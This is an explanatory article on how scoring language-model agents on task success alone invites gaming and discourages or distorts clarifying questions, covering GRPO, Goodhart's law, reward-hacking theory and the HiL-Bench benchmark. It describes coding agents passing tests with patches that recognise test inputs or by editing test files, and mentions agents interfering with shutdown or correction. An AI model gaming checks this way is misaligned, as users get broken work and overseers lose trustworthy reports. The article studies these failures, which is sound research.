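# Agents scored on task success alone: how the score is gamed, and what rewards for good interaction change

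## What does it mean to score an agent on task success alone?

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that runs commands the model writes. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which returns text to a person and waits, an agent works in a loop. The model writes a short structured command, known as a tool call, and the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model uses to produce its next command. Tools can search the web, open a file, run a program or edit code. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on its steps.

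Developers mostly train and test these agents on whether they complete the task. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, describe this as the general state of the field and argue that it neglects how agents interact with people. They write a session of $T$ steps as the sequence $(a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$, where each $a$ is the model's reasoning and tool call, and the $o$ after it is the observation the tool returns. The agent asks the user a question by calling a tool named ask_user, and the user's reply comes back as the observation. Asking is therefore one action among many, like opening a file, and nothing in the set-up requires the agent to do it.

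Suppose a coding agent maintains a program that exports customer records to a spreadsheet, and a user reports that the export breaks when a customer has no address. Sensible fixes include leaving the address cell blank, skipping the customer, or stopping with a clear error message. The user needs the blank cell because a billing system later counts the rows, but the user didn't mention that in the report. The task is underspecified, meaning its instructions omit information needed to do it correctly. The agent can look for hints in the code, guess, or ask the user a clarifying question.

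Running tests is the usual way to decide whether an agent has succeeded at a software task. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes the two stages of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark. First, the agent receives a real issue from the code-hosting site GitHub with a snapshot of the project, and proposes a change to the code (a patch). Scripts then apply the patch, run the project's tests and compute the score. In the export example, a test the agent never sees might export a customer without an address and check that the row is present with an empty cell.

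### Training on the outcome

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. The model's current way of choosing actions is called its policy. An outcome reward depends only on whether the attempt completed the task. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the result passes a check and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives this form for answers compared with a key.

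A reward of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes the comparison between attempts at the same task. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network, which saves memory and computation, and uses the group's average instead. The model makes $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and attempt $i$ receives the advantage

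$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable. Here are four attempts at the export bug:

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked which behaviour the user wanted, wrote the blank-cell repair | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Asked the same question, then made an unrelated coding mistake | 0 | −1 |
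| 3 | Guessed that the program should skip the customer | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Guessed that the cell should be blank | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages come out at plus or minus 1. (Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator, which gives 0.87 in place of 1 and changes nothing else.)

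Attempts 1 and 4 receive the same credit, although one agent found out what the user wanted and the other got lucky. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) also criticises benchmarks that reward only correct execution, because they score a lucky guess at a missing requirement the same as asking about it. The credit is also coarse within an attempt. Under outcome supervision, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same normalised reward to every token (a word or fragment of a word) of the output, so every token of the question in attempt 1 gets +1. The same question in attempt 2 gets −1 because of a later, unrelated coding mistake. Sun and colleagues exclude the tokens the agent didn't write, such as the user's replies, but the agent's question and its mistake still get the same reward.

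In this group, training made one question more likely and the other less likely, and did the same with the two guesses. Over many groups, asking becomes more common only to the extent that the answers raise the pass rate, because an outcome reward neither rewards nor penalizes the question itself. If all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero, even if one attempt asked the user nine questions and another asked none.

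Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the single success receives about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If that success was a guess, training reinforces the guess more strongly than it did in the table. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. The single success then receives +0.75, compared with +0.5 for each success in the group with two successes. Neither version distinguishes an attempt that guesses from one that asks a question if both pass.

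### Simulated users and judge models

When an agent trains with an ask_user tool, someone or something has to answer its questions. Sun and colleagues ran eight attempts per task for 200 training steps, which means thousands of conversations, far too many for volunteers. Researchers therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The standard method starts with a precise task, which one model rewrites into a vague version for the agent. The simulator keeps the precise version and answers from it. In the export example, the precise version would include the blank cell, so the simulator would mention it if the agent asked. If the agent asked about something the precise version didn't cover, the simulator might reply "I don't know".

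The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders simulated users by difficulty, from cooperative users completing a task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones. It finds that reward design becomes more complex as the users become more difficult, from a single success signal to separate reward models for each added layer of behaviour.

A judge model is a language model that grades an agent's output or conduct. Developers use one when a fixed rule cannot grade reliably, for example to decide whether a freely worded answer means the same as the reference answer, or whether the agent respected a request about how to communicate. The same model can also simulate the user. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, each simulated user has one of 20 preferences about interaction. Fixed rules check six of them, for example by testing whether the agent asked anything at all. For the other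 14, the simulator also acts as judge, following a written rubric. The two roles are still worth distinguishing, because a bad simulator gives the agent wrong information about the task, while a bad judge gives it the wrong reward.

### The proxy and the true objective

The score is a proxy reward, whether it comes from a test suite, an answer key or a judge. Training maximises it as a stand-in for the true objective, which is everything somebody wants from the work, including what nobody measures. For the export bug, the true objective includes fixing the blank cell, keeping other customers' exports working, writing code that a colleague can read next year, and not interrupting the user to ask something the code already answers.

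In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ as $r^{\star}(x,y)$, the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, and the gap between them as $\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$. They attribute the gap to compression. What people want has many dimensions and the reward has only one, so many different behaviours get the same score, as attempts 1 and 4 did. Wang and colleagues think automatic checks only partly deserve their reputation for being hard to fool, because such a check is objective but narrow, covering only the end result and not how the agent got there. Judge models have a different weakness, which is that training against one optimises towards another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

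A gap of this kind may do no harm until somebody optimizes for the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when somebody starts using it as a means of control. This is known as Goodhart's law, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

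There is more than one way for the regularity to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four, and each has a counterpart in the training of agents:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. A developer who keeps only the attempts that passed keeps the good repairs and the lucky guesses together.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Passing the tests is decent evidence of a correct repair among patches that programmers ordinarily write, and much weaker evidence among the strange patches that long training can turn up.
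- *Causal*: the designer acts on the proxy, or on something upstream of it, and the action itself breaks the link with the goal. A developer notices that patches with new tests attached tend to be right, because careful work produces both, and instructs the agent to attach tests to everything. The number of tests rises and correctness does not.
- *Adversarial*: another actor, with goals of its own, causes the collapse. An agent that can edit the test files changes the test so that it passes.

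Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure, though it is often mild. The best-scoring attempts are still good, but not as good as their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the extremal kind is harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal kind in reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a reward model may learn to score length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

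The same 2022 paper set the adversarial kind aside, on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies, but warned that this could change. It has changed, and Wang and colleagues now list rewritten tests among the exploits of coding agents. Manheim and Garrabrant's "cobra effect", a subtype of the adversarial variant, fits rather well. A colonial government in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The government had given people its metric as a goal, and reinforcement learning is designed to give an agent its goal in the same way.

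How much damage to expect depends on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law* studies the simple case $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only a very weak form of the law appears. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the top values of $M$ correlate negatively with $G$, so past some point selecting harder on $M$ lowers $G$. For a coding agent, a large error would be a worthless patch that gets full marks, so the damage depends on how often the agent can produce such patches.

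### When a reward is hackable

Reward hacking, as people commonly use the term, means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers, or fails to raise, the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and it is a little narrower. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under the first reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ the same under the second. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

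$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\pi$ writes honest repairs that both pass the tests and work for the user 90% of the time. Suppose $\pi'$ writes patches that recognise the test inputs and return the expected values. These patches always pass the tests but work for the user only 20% of the time. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.2.

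Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores better for cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair is hackable. If the reward counts two of the three rooms, no such reversal exists. They conclude that leaving things out is harmless only while everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. An agent's success score omits quite a lot, so it may not meet this condition.

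If a policy that guesses and a policy that asks both pass 90% of the time, and the user prefers the one that asks, the proxy fails to separate them but doesn't reverse the user's preference. If the asking policy then makes slightly more coding mistakes and passes 89% of the time, the proxy scores guessing higher, while the user, who cares about more than one percentage point, still prefers asking. This is roughly why the paper's main theorem is so discouraging. Once the set of policies is rich enough to allow small adjustments of probability in every direction, the only proxies that cannot be hacked are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where one of the two rewards is constant. For finite sets of policies, other unhackable proxies do exist, subject to a minor technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found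 missing from the original statement.

The definition counts any harmful switch that exists, though, even if training would never find it, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it conservative. Experimenters tend to need a definition they can check after a training run. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses one from Laidlaw and co-workers. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, for instance the agent before training. Hacking has occurred if the policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. Checking this still requires some independent measurement of the true reward, which is usually the hard part.

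### Two faults of a success score

A success score can go wrong in two ways, which need different solutions. It can give credit for work the agent did not do. The patch that recognises the test inputs scores 1 because the test passes, but the user's next export breaks as before. The score can also omit things the user cares about. An agent that really fixes the bug also scores 1, even if it asked seven questions, five of which the code would have answered, and spread them over an afternoon when the user had asked for all questions at the start.

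A perfect test of the task would help tell the faults apart. It would catch the fake repair but still pass the agent with the seven questions, because that agent did complete the task. Changing that agent's score would require measuring something else, such as the user's effort or the agent's respect for the user's preferences. Metrics and rewards that measure such things are called interaction objectives.

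Guessing can fall under either heading, depending on the test. Attempt 4 guessed correctly about the blank cell, so even a perfect test passes it, and the score omits that the agent took a risk on the user's behalf without telling them. If a weaker test checks only that the export doesn't crash, attempt 3 also passes and gets credit for work it didn't do, since it silently drops customers from the billing count. A stronger test would fail attempt 3 but still pass attempt 4. A reward for good questions might change attempt 4, but attempt 3's fake repair would still get full marks for the task under the weak test. The reward is also one more proxy, since a simulator or a judge model usually has to grade the questions.

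## Why would a reward for success alone teach an agent not to ask, or to ask too much?

An outcome reward affects clarifying questions only through the pass rate, but users also care about the time they spend answering and about wrong work that looks finished, which can do more damage than no work at all. Assigning rough values to both shows which questions a user would want and where an outcome reward would train the agent to behave differently.

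### When a question is worth its cost

Count a correct job as worth 1 to the user. Let $p_0$ be the agent's chance of success if it doesn't ask, and $p_1$ its chance once it has the answer. Let $c$ be the user's cost of answering, and $L$ the loss when the agent delivers wrong work as finished. On average the user gets $p_0 - (1-p_0)L$ without the question and $p_1 - (1-p_1)L - c$ with it. Subtracting one from the other, the user gains from the question when

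$$(p_1 - p_0)(1 + L) > c.$$

The factor is $1+L$ because each extra success adds a correct job and also removes a wrong one.

In the export bug example, let $c = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, with all numbers invented. Asking how the export should treat a missing address raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9, so the question is worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, or twenty times $c$. Asking which of two existing helper functions to call raises the chance from 0.90 to 0.91. That question is worth 0.02, which is less than $c$, so the user would rather the agent picked one. If a mistake could corrupt the billing records and $L$ were 9, the same question would be worth 0.1, and the user would want the agent to ask it.

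The difference between $p_0$ and $p_1$ can be very large in practice. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* plants three to five gaps or contradictions in each task's instructions. It keeps a task only if reference models pass it at most 5% of the time without the answers and at least one model passes close to 90% of the time with all of them. Even with $L = 0$, a full set of answers would then be worth about 0.85 of the value of a completed job. A single answer is worth much less, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that asks one question and guesses the rest therefore earns hardly more than one that guesses everything, so asking is harder to learn from the outcome than the 0.85 suggests.

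An outcome reward sets $c$ and $L$ to zero, which reduces the condition to $p_1 > p_0$. Asking either question about the export now increases the expected reward, by 0.5 for the one about missing addresses and by 0.01 for the one about helper functions.

Putting the penalty $L$ for wrong work back into the reward, with no other change, would change nothing in GRPO. Rewards of 1 and $-L$ are a stretched and shifted copy of 1 and 0, and the advantage formula cancels both changes. (Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it takes larger steps in the same direction.) The penalty matters only when the agent has something to weigh against it, such as a deduction for asking or the option of handing the job back unfinished.

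### Silent users and free answers

What the agent learns about asking also depends on who answers during training. Suppose a simulated user gives a useful answer with probability $q$, and that answer raises the chance of success by $\Delta$. Asking also uses up a turn, which leaves the agent fewer steps and lowers the chance of success by a small amount $s$. Training then makes the agent ask more often when $q\Delta > s$. The consequences below are deductions from this condition, not experimental findings. Sun and colleagues measured what success-only training did to one agent, and a later section gives their results.

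If nobody answers, $q$ is zero and $p_1$ equals $p_0$, so the question only uses up a turn. Attempts that ask might pass 48% of the time and attempts that don't 50%, so over many groups the agent gradually learns not to ask. The loss is much larger if the software treats a question in plain text as the agent's final message. The attempt then ends with the bug unrepaired, and asking loses all of $p_0$. A person who later uses the agent might be glad to answer, but training has made the agent unlikely to ask.

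Now let the simulated user answer everything, instantly and free of charge. Any question with $\Delta > s$ pays, however little it helps. Suppose an agent could ask five questions about a job, each less useful than the one before, with $c = 0.05$ and $L = 1$ as above and turns so plentiful that $s$ is close to zero:

| Question | Gain in chance of success | Net worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.55 |
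| 2 | 0.10 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.003 | −0.044 |

The user would want three questions, for a total gain of 0.71. The outcome reward is highest when the agent asks all five, which reduces the user's gain to about 0.64. The loss from over-asking is small in this example, but it would be larger for a busier user with a higher $c$.

When questions carry no penalty, an agent can also learn to ask for information it should find itself. Suppose the code already shows what happens to missing phone numbers, and the agent would need six steps to find and read the right file. Asking the simulated user takes one step. That leaves five more steps for the repair, so the outcome reward favours asking, although most real users would tell the agent to check the code.

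How strongly training encourages or discourages a question depends on how much the question changes the pass rate. If a question raises the pass rate by 0.5, ten attempts with it and ten without are enough to show the benefit. If it raises the rate by 0.01, from around 50%, it would take roughly 20,000 attempts of each kind before the difference reached twice its standard error. A run of a few hundred training steps may therefore never teach the agent to ask questions four and five. It won't teach the agent to stop asking them either, so their number probably depends on the model's habits before training. Similarly, training pushes the agent toward silence only weakly when a question wastes a turn and lowers the pass rate by two percentage points, but strongly when asking ends the attempt.

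### Right-or-wrong grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument to explain why models answer factual questions with plausible falsehoods (hallucinations) instead of admitting that they don't know. Most tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and requests for clarification. Because a guess has at least some chance of scoring 1 and an abstention always scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way, including SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for abstaining.

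They propose telling the model in the question that a wrong answer loses $L$ points and that "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability $p_0$ of being right is then worth $p_0 - (1-p_0)L$, which is positive only if

$$p_0 > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing is better than abstaining only above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The penalty corresponds to the loss $L$ in the inequality for questions, and it affects the choice here because the model can abstain instead of guessing. With $L = 3$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, guessing is worth −1 and abstaining 0. If the model can also ask, asking subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and the answer raises its chance of being right to 0.9, then asking is worth $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.05 = 0.55$, more than guessing or abstaining.

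In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea by giving four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They also tried a simple technique to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the technique reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, every model scored higher with the technique at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. This is decent evidence that the scoring rule changes which methods look good to developers. It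 is weaker evidence about training, because the team didn't train any models on the new scores.

For agents, the argument predicts guessing only in some settings, because an abstention ends the exchange but a question can continue it. On a test that allows a single reply, a question counts as the final answer and scores 0, much as it does in training where a question ends the attempt. When a user can respond, right-or-wrong grading may well favour asking, since the grader marks only the work done after the user's reply.

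Kalai and colleagues also leave out uncertainty about what the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. The export bug is a similar case. Their reasoning about abstention probably still applies to such cases, though, because it holds for any beliefs about how the grader will mark an answer, and those can include beliefs about what the user meant.

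### Why unmeasured qualities can fall

An outcome reward omits many things, including the burden on the user of answering questions and the damage from wrong work. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when omitting a quality from the reward makes that quality worse.

The model has a person, a robot, and a world with $n$ attributes that the person cares about. The person's utility rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute also uses up limited resources, so at the limit, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. The robot receives a proxy for the person's utility that depends on fewer than $n$ of the attributes, and it keeps improving that proxy as far as the resource constraint allows.

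If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still trade a little of an omitted attribute for more of one that the proxy counts, so it wouldn't have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this needn't be bad, as the gains could outweigh the losses. Their main theorem assumes, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for instance, when each attribute has suitably diminishing returns. Under that assumption, fully optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

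They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the optimiser shifts resources, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so it does not reveal when utility starts to fall. This suggests that early training on success might well improve an agent's treatment of users too, with the harm coming later.

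In practice, there is a limit to how bad an agent's interaction can get. For example, an agent cannot ask more questions than it has turns. The result about unlimited harm therefore matters less here than the simpler point that optimisation worsens the qualities a reward leaves out when they use resources that could improve the qualities it counts.

Economists had worked on a similar problem with employees. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares people who write contracts with people who design AI systems, because both have to turn their goals into something they can implement and both run into the limits of doing so. In the classic model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying for a measured task makes the worker do more of it and draws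 attention away from the rest. Critics of paying teachers by test scores made this objection, expecting teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teach the basic skills on the test instead.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home-improvement contractor whose situation is close to an agent's. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor finds an hour of attention equally tiring whichever of these it goes to. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, because even a small bonus would move all of the contractor's attention to finishing on time.

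In a milder version, suppose an agent has 100 units of attention to divide between passing the tests ($e_1$) and dealing well with the user ($e_2$). The user's value is $\sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}$, so both qualities matter and both have diminishing returns. An even split gives $7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14$. If only the tests earn reward, the agent puts all 100 units into them. The value from passing tests rises from 7.07 to 10, but the value from dealing well with the user falls to zero, so the total drops to 10.

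Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage would not work in GRPO. They assume that people like working up to a point, and that within that range a worker on a fixed wage will divide attention as the employer prefers. In GRPO, a constant reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing. The nearest equivalent is probably to train less hard on the success score and keep more of the model's existing behaviour.

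A trained agent is unlikely to be as single-minded as the one in that example, because it brings other habits with it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this. Let $w_i$ be the true importance of quality $i$, and $r_i$ the weight it has in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if quality $i$ had the weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not}.$$

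The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent has already absorbed. Wang and Huang assume a fixed budget of effort and diminishing returns on each quality. They prove that no unmeasured quality receives more effort than it would in the best allocation for the user, and that each receives strictly less whenever every quality gets some effort in both allocations. Returning to the 100 units of attention, with all weights equal to 1:

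| $\lambda$ | Attention to the tests | Attention to the user | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the user loses only about 5% of the value, although the attention they receive has fallen by more than half. So the loss that the theorem guarantees may be small.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools. They assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that some fraction of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent used one tool's output correctly in the other. If every pair counted, 5 tools would give 15 qualities and 20 tools would give 210. An evaluation budget that grew in proportion to the number of tools would therefore cover a shrinking share of the qualities. The worry is plausible, but the paper is purely theoretical.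 Wang and Huang propose testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools and tracking the unmeasured qualities, but they haven't run that test.

### When the qualities do not compete

These results all depend on the qualities competing for something: a resource in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, attention in Holmstrom and Milgrom's, and effort in Wang and Huang's. For a language-model agent, the obvious candidates are its limited steps and the limited amount of text it can read and write. Some good conduct uses a lot of both, such as reading the code before asking the user a question. But an agent that had to guess could say so with one sentence in its last message ("I left the address blank and kept the row"), which uses almost no steps or text and doesn't affect the tests. An outcome reward gives the agent no reason to add that sentence, but competition for steps and text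 hardly explains why training would remove it.

Good interaction can also be a route to success, in which case the argument may even point the other way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cover this in their teacher example. When the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, and the worker puts some effort into both, the best strength of bonus for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

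$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ describes how effort on one task changes the difficulty of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ describes how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder. Suppose $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0.8$. If the tasks compete, with $C_{12}/C_{22} = 0.5$, the best bonus for the measured task is 0.6. If they are independent, it is 1. If they help each other, with a ratio of −0.5, it is 1.4, so the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than if the unmeasured one didn't exist.

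Asking a needed question is in the helpful category when the user answers, because the answer raises the chance of passing. Wang and Huang accept that links between qualities weaken their result, but claim, without proof, that some under-investment persists as long as the links are imperfect. This claim is compatible with Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, because effort on an unmeasured quality can rise with the reward for the measured one and still fall short of what the user would choose.

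An agent can also ask too many questions. The one that asked five when the user wanted three took up too much of the user's time. Saving that time competed with passing the task and had no weight in the reward. Anyone who claims that success-only training damages interaction therefore has to specify which quality suffers, and whether that quality helps the agent pass, hinders it, or does neither.

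### Agents that are uncertain about the goal

One response is to reward good questions or penalize bad ones. This requires combining several rewards into one number, which a later section covers. Asking has value without a separate bonus in an assistance game, where a person and an agent both receive the person's payoff but only the person knows what that payoff is. The agent starts with probabilities over the possible goals and revises them based on what the person says and does.

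For the export bug, suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to the blank cell, 0.3 to skipping the customer and 0.2 to an error message. Suppose also that it can write any of the three correctly and that the user answers truthfully. With $L = 1$ and $c = 0.05$, guessing the blank cell is worth $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ and asking is worth $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$, so the agent asks. If comments in the code had raised the probability of the blank cell to 0.98, guessing would be worth 0.96, so the agent would guess without asking. The agent switches from asking to guessing at a probability of 0.975, the threshold given by the inequality at the start of this section with $p_1 = 1$.

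The question is valuable because its answer can change the repair the agent makes. If it couldn't, asking would gain nothing and still lower the payoff by 0.05. An agent facing a hidden test is also uncertain about what counts as success, so even an outcome reward can teach it to ask. But the payoff in the assistance game also includes the user's time and the damage from wrong work, from which the agent can learn when to stop asking.

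An agent that is uncertain about its goal also has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn about the goal from the correction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* counts the off-switch game, which concerns whether an agent lets a person shut it down, as a misalignment problem for a related reason: people want agents to place the same value on being shut down or modified as humans place on it, or at least not to mind.

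Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion about correction with a different model. Their robot has no uncertainty and asks nothing, but the person can replace its proxy at regular intervals or switch it off. In the worst case this helps little, because a robot that wastes resources can do harm before the first correction, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the intervals between corrections, the person can keep choosing a proxy made of the attributes that matter most at that moment. Utility then rises at each step until too many attributes matter equally. If the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant, utility converges to its maximum. These results depend on the robot not interfering with the person's ability to change the proxy.

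Training an agent on an assistance game is harder than defining the game, because someone has to specify how much of a burden answering is for the user and how much is lost when the work is wrong. Both vary between users and between jobs, and any estimate of them used in training is another proxy.

The agent's probabilities also have to be roughly right. Suppose it gave its guess about the blank cell a 0.99 chance of being right when the true chance was 0.5. It would skip the question, expecting a payoff of 0.98, but the user would get 0 on average, compared with 0.95 if the agent had asked. The negative SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues found suggest that such overconfidence is common, at least on hard factual questions.

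## How often do current agents fail to seek information they need?

Several teams built benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 that hide information an agent needs, give it a way to ask, and count how often it asks. The results differ a lot, mostly because the benchmarks hide different information and their simulated users answer differently.

### Hidden gaps in coding and database tasks

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, contains 300 tasks. In half of them the agent changes the code of a real software project, and in the other half it writes an SQL query to answer a plain-English question about a database. Human annotators edited existing benchmark tasks to plant 1,131 gaps, an average of 3.8 per task. About 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such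 as "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

Every gap had to meet seven criteria:

- *Realism*: it could plausibly come up in real engineering or data work.
- *Criticality*: work that ignores it is wrong or unusable, and a little polish wouldn't fix it.
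- *Objectivity*: a single exact answer resolves it.
- *Vast search space*: the agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying every option. Common defaults, such as three retries, don't qualify.
- *Independence*: the answer to one gap doesn't reveal the answer to another.
- *No contamination*: the answer appears nowhere the agent can look.
- *Non-contrived*: it grows out of the existing task, so a reasonable engineer might think to consider it.

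Together, these criteria mean that an agent can pass reliably only by asking. The benchmark therefore isolates whether agents ask, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary work requires asking. For example, the missing address in the export bug might not meet the criteria, because many programmers would guess that the cell should be blank.

Most of the gaps are also hard to see at the start. To check this, the Scale AI team gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL task descriptions and the asking tool, but no access to the databases or their documentation. It asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both halves often appear in the task description itself. To do well, an agent therefore has to start work, notice that something is missing, and stop to ask, rather than ask all its questions up front.

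The agent asks questions through a tool named ask_human, and a fixed open model (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets a gap, the agent receives the exact answer. Otherwise, it receives the words "irrelevant question". A question on the right topic counts as irrelevant if it is too broad, and a question that covers two gaps gets the answer to at most one. For example, asking what to write in the address cell would succeed, but asking how the export should handle incomplete records might fail. A human colleague would probably answer either question, so some of the failures below come from questions that a real user might have accepted.

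### Scoring the questions with Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with a metric called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that at least one such question resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions that resolve four of them. Its recall is 80%, but only 4 of the 50 questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is $2 \times 0.08 \times 0.8 / 0.88$, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't make up for many irrelevant questions by eventually asking the relevant ones.

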